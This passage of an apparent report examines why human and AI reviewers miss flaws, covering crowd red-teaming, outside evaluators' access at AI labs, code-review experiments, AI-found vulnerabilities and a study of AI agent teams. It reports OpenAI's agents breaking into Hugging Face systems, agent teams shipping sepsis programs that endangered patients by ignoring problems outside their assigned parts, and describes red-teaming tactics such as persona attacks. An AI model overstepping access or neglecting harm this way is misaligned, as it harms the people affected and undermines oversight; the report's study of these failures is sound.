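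Kennedy and colleagues argue that such exercises work and that other countries could copy them. Several of the researchers belong to Humane Intelligence, the nonprofit that organised the exercises, and the paper does not compare the public's findings with those of a professional team on the same models. A large crowd can also be less varied than it looks. People who volunteer for a red-teaming contest probably like technical puzzles, and choosing the highest scorers for the next round favours those who were good at the first set.

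The organiser's rules also influence what a crowd finds. In August 2025, OpenAI offered $500,000 in prizes for new vulnerabilities in two models it had released for anyone to download. Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals*, welcomed the contest but noted that OpenAI asked only for problems nobody had reported before. It was unclear which problems OpenAI already knew about or whether it had fixed them. Someone who could show that a well-known failure was still harming people had little reason to enter.

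### Outside evaluators at AI companies

AI companies have traditionally shown outside reviewers rather little, which limits what they can examine. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI gave METR access to the model and its written reasoning, along with answers to a questionnaire. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before publication.

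Pressure for deeper access grew after OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. The outside researchers who investigated the break-in had six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. In September, Anthropic proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised such evaluators "employee-like access".

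Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly dispute without revealing what they cover. Other evaluators have less favourable terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

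Redactions can matter a great deal, as they did in METR's separate study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. METR spent about 11 weeks on company data and staff interviews and published its conclusions on 5 November. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, and that METR acknowledged the public would have to trust its judgement more than was ideal. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the work harder for others to check. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up. That may be a good reason to withhold them, but without them other researchers cannot spot a mistake that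 both METR and Anthropic missed.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, each with a narrower task. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* collects the terms from the announcements.

| Organisation | What it examines at OpenAI | A limit on the work |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months |
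| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that its own tests may have missed | Only that run at first, with a second assessment still under discussion |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | About six weeks, with no publication of results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

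The Transluce assessment most directly addresses shared blind spots, since it examines what OpenAI's tests leave out. But Mowshowitz points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. The first assessments also concentrate on training and internal use, so they would do little to reveal a flaw in, say, a hospital's medication scheduler built on an OpenAI model.

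Critics objected most to the limits on contact with staff. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She said employees are valuable because "they help you find your blind spots." If someone OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards yet exist for this work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

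Both companies choose their evaluators, which could make an evaluator reluctant to offend them. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, but NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that it receives access and free use of models, which it would lose if a company stopped inviting it. Even an evaluator who isn't worried about offending a company can miss the same flaws as the company, because the evaluator reads documents the company selected and interviews people it approved. If those people all misunderstand how a safeguard works, the evaluator may well misunderstand it too. An engineer on another team who understood the safeguard could correct the mistake, but only if the engineer and the evaluator were free to talk.

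Apollo's agreement bars it from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

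## During the search: why reviewers look at a flaw and do not see it

A skilled reviewer can read a faulty line of code without noticing the flaw. This happened to many participants in two experiments on code review, though a short instruction to look for security problems made it much less common. Psychologists have studied similar failures for decades, mainly in people who search images, such as radiologists and baggage screeners. Their explanations may well apply to people who review code or attack chatbots, but researchers have tested only some of these explanations in those settings.

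### When nobody mentions security

In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz, Fregnan and colleagues asked 146 people to review about 140 lines of code from a program that manages employees' holidays. Most worked in software, and 105 had at least three years of professional experience. The researchers told participants that the study was about improving code review, without mentioning security.

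Each participant received one of two versions at random. Eighty people received a version with the same database flaw as the search box described earlier. The other 66 received a version that accepted a number without checking its limits, so an employee could gain an unintended benefit by entering a negative one. Checking the input first would fix either flaw, but textbooks teach the database attack, while the negative-number flaw has no famous example.

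On the first pass, 52 of the 80 people (65%) found the database flaw, but only 14 of the 66 (21%) found the negative-number flaw. The researchers then told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and let those who had missed it look again. On the second pass, 13 of the remaining 28 people found the database flaw and 7 of the remaining 52 found the negative-number flaw. Sixty participants never found the flaw in their code, and 45 of them had the negative-number version.

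The 20 people who found the flaw after the warning evidently knew enough to recognise it. Many said they had been checking whether the code was correct or well written. The experiment had no group that reread the code without a warning, so some of them might have found the flaw on a second reading anyway. But the researchers had also planted an ordinary bug, and nobody who missed it on the first reading found it on the second. Rereading alone may therefore not have helped much, although by then people were looking for something else.

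The warning did little to help people who didn't know what to look for. Some people who never found their flaw said they lacked the knowledge or experience. Eight people with the negative-number version mistook the ordinary bug for the vulnerability.

Developers may also think about security less than they believe. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (Braz and Bacchelli, 2022) surveyed 182 practitioners and first asked what kinds of problem they look for when reviewing code. Only nine mentioned security, but once the survey brought it up, 111 said they always consider it.

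### What a short instruction changed

*Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) directly tested the effect of an instruction by giving 150 people 160 lines of code for registering users on a website. The code had two vulnerabilities. It wrote the user's password into a log file when a database error occurred, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, an old scrambling method that attackers can break quickly.

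The researchers divided the participants into four groups. One group received no instruction about security. The other three learned that the researchers were interested in security problems, and two of these also had to work through a checklist. One used a general checklist of 22 questions, and the other used a tailored checklist of seven, all relevant to this code. Both checklists included questions that pointed towards the two flaws.

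| What the reviewers received | People | Found the password in the log | Found the weak scrambling method |
|---|---|---|---|
| No security instruction | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Security instruction | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Instruction and general checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Instruction and tailored checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

Instructed reviewers were about three times as likely as uninstructed ones to find a vulnerability. Of the 33 uninstructed people, 8 (24%) found at least one flaw, compared with 84 of the 117 people (72%) in the other three groups. The paper describes the instructed reviewers as eight times more likely, but this is an odds ratio. The odds of success are the number of people who succeed divided by the number who fail, which gives 8/25, or 0.32, for the uninstructed people and 84/33, or about 2.55, for the others. Dividing 2.55 by 0.32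 gives about eight. The paper's "seven times" for the holiday program is also an odds ratio, and the database flaw was about three times as likely to be found on the first pass.

The checklists made no measurable difference. With about 40 people in each group, a modest benefit could have gone undetected, but there was no sign of a large one. Some participants read the checklist only after finishing their review, or ignored it. One participant thought MD5 was a good choice, and asking whether the program uses a safe method can't help someone who already believes it does. Older studies of formal code inspections have conflicting results on whether checklists help. This experiment also didn't test a checklist without the instruction, so a team that never mentions security might still benefit from one.

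The participants in both experiments were volunteers recruited through personal contacts, social media and online forums. Their only reward was a $5 donation to charity. Of the 522 people who opened the website-registration experiment, only 165 finished it. The code was short, it came from an unfamiliar project, and nobody would suffer if a reviewer missed something. People may pay closer attention to code that their own customers will use. But real changes are often longer, and reviewers have to fit them in around other work. In the website-registration experiment, people who reported longer interruptions were less likely to find the password in the log.

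### Attention directed elsewhere

Psychologists call it inattentional blindness when people fail to notice something plainly visible because their attention is on something else. In the classic demonstration, people watch a video of two teams passing balls and count the passes made by the team in white shirts. An actor in a gorilla suit walks into the middle of the game, thumps her chest and leaves. About half the viewers don't report seeing her.

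Drew, Võ and Wolfe showed in 2013 that experts can make this mistake in their own field. They asked radiologists to search lung scans for nodules, which are small, white and round, and inserted a picture of a large black gorilla into one scan. Most of the radiologists missed it. *Normal blindness* (Wolfe, Kosovicheva and Wolfe, 2022), a review of research on such errors, reports that eye-tracking showed they had almost always looked at or near the gorilla.

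Wolfe and colleagues explain that people can identify only some of the objects in view during each glance, and what they are searching for influences which ones they select. A radiologist looking for small white spots tends to skip a large black shape. In another version of the video experiment, viewers who counted passes by the team in black were more likely to notice the black gorilla.

Expertise can make this worse. In *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, Robson and Tangen (2023) hid a gorilla in a fingerprint and found that professional analysts were more likely than novices to miss a large one. They think this is probably a sign of skill, because experts have learned to filter out irrelevant detail. Experienced code reviewers presumably filter in a similar way, which saves time but can make them miss a flaw in a part of the code that usually doesn't matter.

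The code experiments fit this account but don't prove it. People checking for tidy code did miss a password being written to a log. But the software in the holiday experiment recorded clicks and keystrokes, not eye movements, so it couldn't show whether a reviewer looked at the faulty line without taking it in, skimmed past it, or considered it and decided it was fine.

One type of image-search experiment that Wolfe and colleagues review comes closer to the difference between the database flaw and the negative number. People searched pictures for three specific objects, such as a particular shoe, and for anything in three categories, such as any fruit. They missed far more of the category items. When the specific objects were much more common, people missed the category items at seven times the rate. Recognising a lemon as a fruit takes longer than recognising a memorised shoe, and people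 who keep finding the shoe quickly may learn to move on before identifying the lemon.

A reviewer who has to look for database attacks and "anything else unsafe" is likewise searching for a specific target and a broad category at the same time. In the picture experiments, people did better with categories when they didn't also have to find specific objects. This suggests making one pass for the known flaws and a separate pass for everything else. That would be easy to try, but the evidence for it comes from photographs of everyday objects.

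### Flaws that hardly ever appear

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered, overlapping pictures. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. They also decided more quickly that a picture contained no tool when tools were rare.

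To see whether this happens in hospitals, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 breast scans into the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. Fifty of the scans showed cancer. Because the researchers added them slowly, cancers made up only about 1% of what the radiologists saw. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Later, six of them read the same 100 scans in a single session, knowing it was a study, and missed 12% of the cancers on average. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six.

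One setting was a working clinic and the other was a laboratory, so they differed in more than the rarity of cancer. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation is unlikely to explain the difference in results, since people should try harder when they believe the patients are real. Their results also resemble those of laboratory experiments in which only the frequency of the target changed.

People miss very rare targets even more often. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players searched for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

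Wolfe and colleagues' 2022 review attributes these misses to two changes in behaviour. People want more evidence before they report something rare, and they give up a fruitless search sooner. Both habits are sensible in ordinary life, where apparent sightings of very rare things are usually mistaken. Paying people to find rare targets helps, but *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that rarity affected performance more than reward did. A reviewer who knows that lives depend on the result may therefore still give up too soon when searching a system that rarely has faults.

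The research on rarity used images, so it applies to code and AI only by analogy. Code reviewers do seem to report vulnerabilities rarely. In Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, only about 1% of review comments concern possible security flaws, according to a study that Braz and colleagues cite. The warning in the holiday experiment may have worked partly because people then knew that there was a flaw. Participants in the website experiment learned from the instruction that security was of interest, but not whether there was anything to find, and the instruction still helped a great deal.

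How often testers find failures varies more in AI red teaming. A tester who attacks a weakly protected chatbot may succeed every few minutes. Someone who reads 2,000 of the emergency-call tool's rankings to find three dangerous ones has a job much more like screening mammograms.

### Stopping after the first find

Finding one problem can make people less likely to find another. Radiologists who notice one abnormality in an image can become less likely to notice a second, according to *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a review of the research. One possible reason is that finding the first makes the search feel complete.

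The evidence from code review is weaker. In the holiday experiment, people who found the ordinary bug were not measurably less likely to find the vulnerability. In the website experiment, 92 people found at least one of the two flaws, and 43 found both. The other 49 may have stopped too early, or they may have been unable to recognise the second flaw. Braz and colleagues recalculated their results as if everyone who found one flaw had found both, and the security instruction still made a clear difference. Early stopping therefore can't explain the instruction's benefit, but the calculation doesn't show how often people stopped early.

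For AI red teamers, a first success can have the opposite effect. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) describes 20 people who tried to make AI systems produce biased statements about groups they belonged to. They struggled at first, but after their first harmful output their attacks became more sophisticated and succeeded more often. Fourteen of them said the 45-minute session was too short.

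But a tester who keeps going can still miss flaws by repeating whatever worked. Suppose a tester gets the pharmacy chatbot to give a dangerous dose by pretending to be a nurse. She might spend the rest of the afternoon pretending to be a doctor, a paramedic and a vet. She would find more successful attacks, but they might all exploit the same weakness, and she would never discover that the chatbot also confuses milligrams with micrograms.

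### Testing what ought to work

People often check an idea by looking for cases that fit it, a habit known as confirmation bias. In 1994, Teasley and colleagues found this habit in software testers, who favoured inputs that the program should handle over ones it should reject. Unlike the research on gorillas and rare targets, this finding comes from software, though from testing programs rather than reading their code.

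A tester could miss the negative-number flaw by asking the holiday program for one, five and ten days, seeing the right answer each time and growing more confident. These tests confirm that the program handles reasonable requests, but none would reveal what happens when somebody asks for minus five days. The equivalent mistake with the emergency-call tool would be to test a hundred clearly described heart attacks but never a caller who gives the wrong symptom first and then corrects it.

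Attackers who break into networks may have similar habits. *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments* (Beltz, Doty and colleagues, 2025) describes three experiments, each with 19 or 20 skilled attackers who spent two eight-hour days in a simulated company network. In two of the experiments, the researchers planted misleading files and other traps, some of which encouraged people to persist with a failing attack. The other experiment had no traps, for comparison. They published the recordings so that others could study how such biases affect an attacker's choices. The participants attacked ordinary computers, so a similar experiment with AI red teamers would still be worth running.

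### Telling reviewers what to look for

The code experiments give review leaders good reason to tell people explicitly to look for security flaws. The instruction takes almost no effort to give, and it raised the share of people who found the password in the log from 3% to 46%. Saying "Please review this carefully" is probably not enough, because the group that wasn't told to look for security flaws had also been asked to take the task seriously.

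It is less clear how specific the instruction should be. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 AI red-teaming exercises and methods and found that instructions varied greatly. Some testers only had to make the AI behave badly, while others received a named risk with detailed subcategories.

The researchers then adapted five real sets of instructions to three kinds of harm, each at three levels of detail. For example, the target could be physical harm at the broadest level, loss of life at the middle level, and help with making a particular poison at the narrowest. They gave the 45 sets of instructions to an AI attacker, which made 22,500 attacks on five models. Both the broadest and the narrowest instructions led to more successful attacks than the middle ones. Instructions that included examples also did better, while those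 that included a definition of harm did worse.

Human testers might respond differently. A high success rate also doesn't mean an attacker has found many different flaws, since the narrowest instruction could produce a hundred successful requests for the same poison. For the emergency-call system, a leader might ask one person to find any way the tool could delay an ambulance, and another to find cases where correcting a symptom doesn't change the ranking. The leader should keep the exact wording of these instructions with the results, as Feffer and colleagues recommend, because readers can't interpret a list of findings without knowing what the testers were asked to look for.

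### Planting known flaws

A leader can measure how much reviewers miss by planting flaws whose locations only the leader knows. Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could use their method as a routine audit. Many countries already require a similar check at airports. Software inserts pictures of guns or explosives into the X-ray images of passengers' bags and notifies screeners when they have spotted one.

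In a software review, the leader would plant flaws in a separate copy of the code, keep a list of them and make sure that none reaches the version that goes into use. If reviewers find 12 of 20 planted flaws, they have missed 40%. But 20 is a small sample, and the 95% confidence interval for their miss rate runs from about 19% to 64%. The result also depends on which flaws the leader chose. If all 20 are textbook database flaws, the result is weak evidence of how often the team would miss an unchecked negative number. Estimating how many real flaws remain requires further assumptions.

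Planting targets may also help people find real ones, though mainly those of the kind planted most often. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to search for two rare letters among similar shapes, and added extra trials that always contained a target. In one experiment, 80% of the planted targets were one letter and 20% the other. Students' detection rate rose from 70.5% to 78.9% for the commonly planted letter, and from 66.9% to 69.9% for the other, an increase that could be due to chance. In another experiment, one letter was never planted, and students got no better at finding it.

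By analogy, a leader who plants only database flaws might train reviewers to find database flaws. Planting a mixture of types would be safer. The leader should also show reviewers the flaws they missed, since Becker and colleagues found that people who received feedback did better overall.

*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, a 2016 study, found that planting cases was no better at reducing misses than having two people read each scan. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven earlier attempts to help people find rare targets. Forcing people to slow down did not help. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback did, and they also increased false alarms. Planting flaws is therefore better supported as a way to measure misses than to prevent them.

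### Rotating tired reviewers

Moving reviewers between tasks is a common suggestion for reducing fatigue. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends it for people who supervise AI agents, to keep them alert and stop them from relying too much on the AI. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) recommends varied projects for AI red teamers, based on research into exhaustion among social workers. Both recommendations are based on concern for reviewers' wellbeing and attention, and neither is backed by a measurement of how many more flaws a rotated team finds. Even without that evidence, there is good reason to limit sessions in which people search for biases about their own groups, since the 20 people who did this became more distressed during the work.

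Rotation also takes time, because a newcomer has to learn how a part works. A leader could test whether rotation is worthwhile by planting similar flaws early and late in the day, then comparing the miss rates of people who switched tasks and people who didn't.

Review times can reveal waning attention without the need to plant flaws. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests checking whether people spend less time on each decision while approving just as many, or spend no longer on complicated cases than on simple ones. If someone checking the emergency-call tool takes four minutes per ranking in the morning and 40 seconds by late afternoon, the leader might ask a colleague to recheck a sample of the afternoon's work. The reviewer may just have become faster, and the recheck would show whether the faster reviews missed more.

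## Searching with AI tools: what they found in reviewed systems, and who checks the results

Planted flaws show which of the leader's chosen flaws reviewers miss. Searching the same system again with a different method can reveal real flaws they missed. AI models have done this on a large scale since April 2026 and have found flaws in software that experts had examined for decades. But people still have to check the findings and repair the flaws, and they have a backlog of this work.

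### Old flaws in well-tested software

Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations, because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company's researchers used it to search for flaws. They put a program and its source code on an isolated system and asked the model, in about a paragraph, to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, ran the program to check suspected flaws and wrote a report if it confirmed one. The researchers gave each copy of the model a different file so that hundreds of copies would not all find the same flaw, and they started with the files that the model had rated most likely to contain flaws. A final copy judged whether each reported flaw was real and worth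 pursuing.

One of the programs was OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The model found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash a machine over the network. The flaw combines two small mistakes, one normally harmless and the other in code that ordinary messages cannot reach. A reviewer who noticed only one of them might reasonably have moved on. The researchers ran the search about a thousand times, for less than $20,000 in total, and also got several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run it would be.

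The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many video services use to read and convert video. A programmer made the original mistake in 2003, and a rewrite in 2010 turned it into a vulnerability. Only a video constructed in a very unusual way triggers it. According to an Anthropic statement reproduced in MacStories' *Claude Mythos Preview Will Only Secure Part of the Internet*, automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching the problem. A test can therefore run a faulty line many times without triggering the flaw. Carlini and colleagues do not consider the FFmpeg flaw critical, because an attacker would struggle to do more with it than crash the program. They write that every human reviewer and automated tool had missed it, though they can know only that nobody had reported it.

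Both flaws are errors in how a program uses memory, which are unusually easy to confirm. A standard tool detects when a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't, so the researchers could quickly separate real flaws from mistaken reports. No such tool exists for a flaw like the one in the emergency-call system's duplicate filter, where every component works as designed. An AI model might still find that kind of flaw, but a person would have to decide whether it was real.

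### HAWK and the experts who reviewed it

HAWK was a digital signature scheme, a mathematical method for proving that a message or website is genuine. Its designers entered it in a NIST competition for schemes that can withstand quantum computers, where it survived two rounds of expert review over two years. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that roughly halves HAWK's effective key strength. For the smallest version, the expected work to recover a secret key fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remain impractical to break, but restoring the intended security would require doubling the key size, and small keys were part of HAWK's appeal. The designers confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme on 29 July (The Hacker News, 2026).

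The individual reviewers missed the flaw, but the wider review caught it before anyone was using HAWK. The competition exists to find such weaknesses before a scheme is in use. Earlier researchers had proved that an efficient way to find a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's mathematics would allow an attack, but they left open whether such a method existed.

Mythos Preview found it in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. The researcher who guided the model had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography. Several copies worked together. One rejected the decisive idea as infeasible, but another found a way to make it work, so the search could have failed with the first copy alone.

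In a related project, Anthropic used a model to look for a better attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. The first runs produced only messages that AES was too well studied for anything easy to remain, and a researcher had to tell the model several times to keep looking for something new. The model found an improved attack after about a week. Two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

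### Project Glasswing's figures

Anthropic used the same model in a larger effort, Project Glasswing. About 50 partner organisations searched their own software with it, while Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave the first results on 22 May. The model had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in the open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Anthropic and six outside security firms had assessed 1,752 of these, judging 90.6% valid and confirming 62.4% as high or critical. By then, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 high or critical flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75.

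Anthropic (2026) last updated its public count on 2 November. The count covers flaws of every severity, including those found by other Claude models, so it isn't comparable with the 75 out of 530. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the equivalent May figures for reports and patches.

| All severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
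| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

The share of flaws patched doubled, but the number of reported flaws without a known patch rose from about 1,500 to almost 4,500. Maintainers don't always announce patches, so some of those flaws may have been patched without Anthropic knowing.

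### Doubts about the figures

Critics have questioned how much these numbers mean. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026), a well-known writer on computer security, complained that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws. He saw "something fishy about the data" and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without giving details. Anthropic withholds details of unpatched flaws to avoid helping attackers. Instead, it publishes a digital fingerprint of each sealed report. When it releases a report, anyone can use the fingerprint to check that the text hasn't changed, though not that the flaw is real.

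In September, VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, compared Anthropic's headline figures with Anthropic's own public ledger of individual findings. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) reports for VulnCheck that Anthropic claimed 421 patched flaws, but the ledger showed only 202. Timing may explain part of the gap, since Anthropic had updated the ledger only twice, but Garrity suspected that nobody had checked it properly. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%.

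Anthropic has since corrected some of its totals. *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that three fell in November, partly because many of the reported findings duplicated one another. Anthropic's "true positive rate", which had reached 94.2%, also counts flaws that somebody had already reported or that the maintainers are unlikely to fix. The rate is good evidence that the model seldom invents flaws, but it doesn't show how many of the flaws the model finds are new or important.

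The results were less impressive for curl, a data-transfer program installed on billions of devices. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) describes a report from a Mythos scan in May that listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg, curl's lead developer, and his colleagues investigated for several hours and accepted one, of low severity. Three were false alarms and the other was an ordinary bug. However, curl was an unusually hard test because its developers had already used other AI tools, which had led to 200 or 300 bug fixes in the previous eight to ten months and exposed perhaps a dozen vulnerabilities. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mainly marketing, but that AI tools in general find flaws far better than older code analysers do.

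In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting known flaws. Its advantage in finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of high and critical vulnerabilities recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 baseline. But Project Glasswing also provided up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. This uncertainty matters little for judging past human reviews, because the flaws were there whichever model could have found them.

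### A lower limit on past misses

These finds show that reviewers left at least a few thousand real flaws in widely used software. Nobody knows how many flaws the software contained, so the finds can't show what share human reviewers miss. Suppose an AI tool finds ten old flaws in each of two programs, and no others remain. If people had already found 490 flaws in the first program and ten in the second, they missed 2% of the flaws in the first and half in the second.

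Reviews may have missed many more vulnerabilities than AI tools have found, because the tools miss flaws too. *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that curl's developers planned to fix 22 vulnerabilities in their 14 October release, one of them "rather significant". Unless most of those flaws entered the code after May, the Mythos scan missed them. Stenberg had also observed in May that AI tools were finding new examples of familiar kinds of error, not new kinds. If so, their findings reveal little about kinds of flaw that nobody has described yet.

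Some of these finds do not show that a reviewer missed anything. A small open-source project may never have had a security review. In other cases, somebody had seen the flaw before the AI tool's report arrived. Garrity counted 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic told them. The flaws found in OpenBSD, FFmpeg and HAWK are stronger evidence that reviews miss vulnerabilities, because experts had already searched all three.

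### When finding is faster than checking

Searching for flaws used to take most of the effort, which limited how many reports maintainers received. Now an AI tool can produce a plausible report in minutes, but an expert still has to reproduce the flaw, judge its severity, and write and test a repair. In October, Stenberg (2026) estimated in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* that assessing each report took hours to days, while the repair was usually quick once he and his colleagues had confirmed the flaw.

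Security reports and enquiries to OpenSSL, whose encryption library protects much of the internet's traffic, rose from about nine a month in 2025 to as many as 70. *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People*, an Infosecurity Magazine article written from inside the project, says that OpenSSL received just over 400 vulnerability reports in 12 months, 43 of which led to published vulnerabilities. The other reports took about as much expert attention, and some took more, because showing that a weakness can't be exploited is often harder than confirming that it can.

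According to Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026), the security vendor Tuskira calculated from Project Glasswing's May figures that maintainers received reports of about 25 verified flaws a day and repaired about 1.5, a ratio of roughly 16.5 to one. "Verified" overstates the checking, since Anthropic had sent 1,129 of those 1,596 reports without an outside check, in some cases because the maintainers wanted them that way. The same calculation on the November figures gives about eight to one.

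Findings are also held up before they reach maintainers. By November, the outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but Anthropic had passed on only 1,862 of them. Some of the rest were duplicates, and others were waiting because Anthropic lacked the capacity to report them. Roughly 28,000 more candidates had received no outside review and had not been sent to maintainers. Many may be duplicates or false alarms, but any real flaws among them are still in the software, and an attacker with a similar tool could find them before they are fixed.

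A backlog can also make people overlook a flaw that has already been reported to them. In May, the Linux creator Linus Torvalds called his project's security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable". Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026) quotes his complaint that different people kept finding the same flaws with the same tools. The duplicates suggest that these people also miss some of the same flaws, and they make a report of something new harder to notice. An expert who has rejected nine reports in a row may give the tenth less attention, as people do when they search for rare targets, though nobody seems to have tested this with bug reports.

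Ranking the reports helps only if the rankings are accurate. If maintainers trust Claude's severity ratings, they may spend days on minor flaws before fixing a more dangerous one. Low ratings can mislead them too, since attackers can chain minor flaws together. According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview built such chains for two of Anthropic's partners, Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, and they used the chains to decide which minor flaws to fix.

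Developers sometimes fix a security flaw in a project's main code but never carry the fix over to a released version, so the flaw remains in software that people use. The researcher Roi Nisimi looks for these missing fixes. Bressers (2026), in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, writes that they used to be very hard to find and are now easy to find, presumably for attackers as well. Even when a fix reaches a release, organisations have to test it before installing it. Tuskira estimates that three to five months pass between a private report and a working repair in a company's systems.

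### Teams of AI agents that check less

AI agents can take over some of the checking, as they already do in the last step of Anthropic's search. But adding agents doesn't guarantee more checking. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams of nine. The agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases while keeping the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up.

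Teams of Mythos Preview agents wrote programs that caught far fewer sepsis patients than programs written by one such agent working alone, a difference of about 59 percentage points. In each team, a manager agent divided the work among eight programmer agents, all running on the same model. The difference was about 35 points for two other recent models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6, and five or less for two less capable ones.

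To find out why, the researchers had another AI model check the records of each run to see whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it endangered patients, and tried to fix it. The Mythos Preview teams did each of these less often than single agents. Their members tended to stick to their assigned parts, even when they saw a problem that a lone agent would have fixed. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on bystanders who fail to help in an emergency when others are present.

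Single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average across the five models. After the researchers adjusted for whether anyone had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it, the gap shrank to about four points. That fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because they observed these behaviours rather than assigning them at random.

Teams did not reliably improve when agents reviewed each other's work, even if the reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety did not reliably help either. Teams did better when one programmer was the safety lead, with the power to change any file. They returned to the level of a single agent most reliably when the manager also wrote a document stating what the whole system had to do to be safe.

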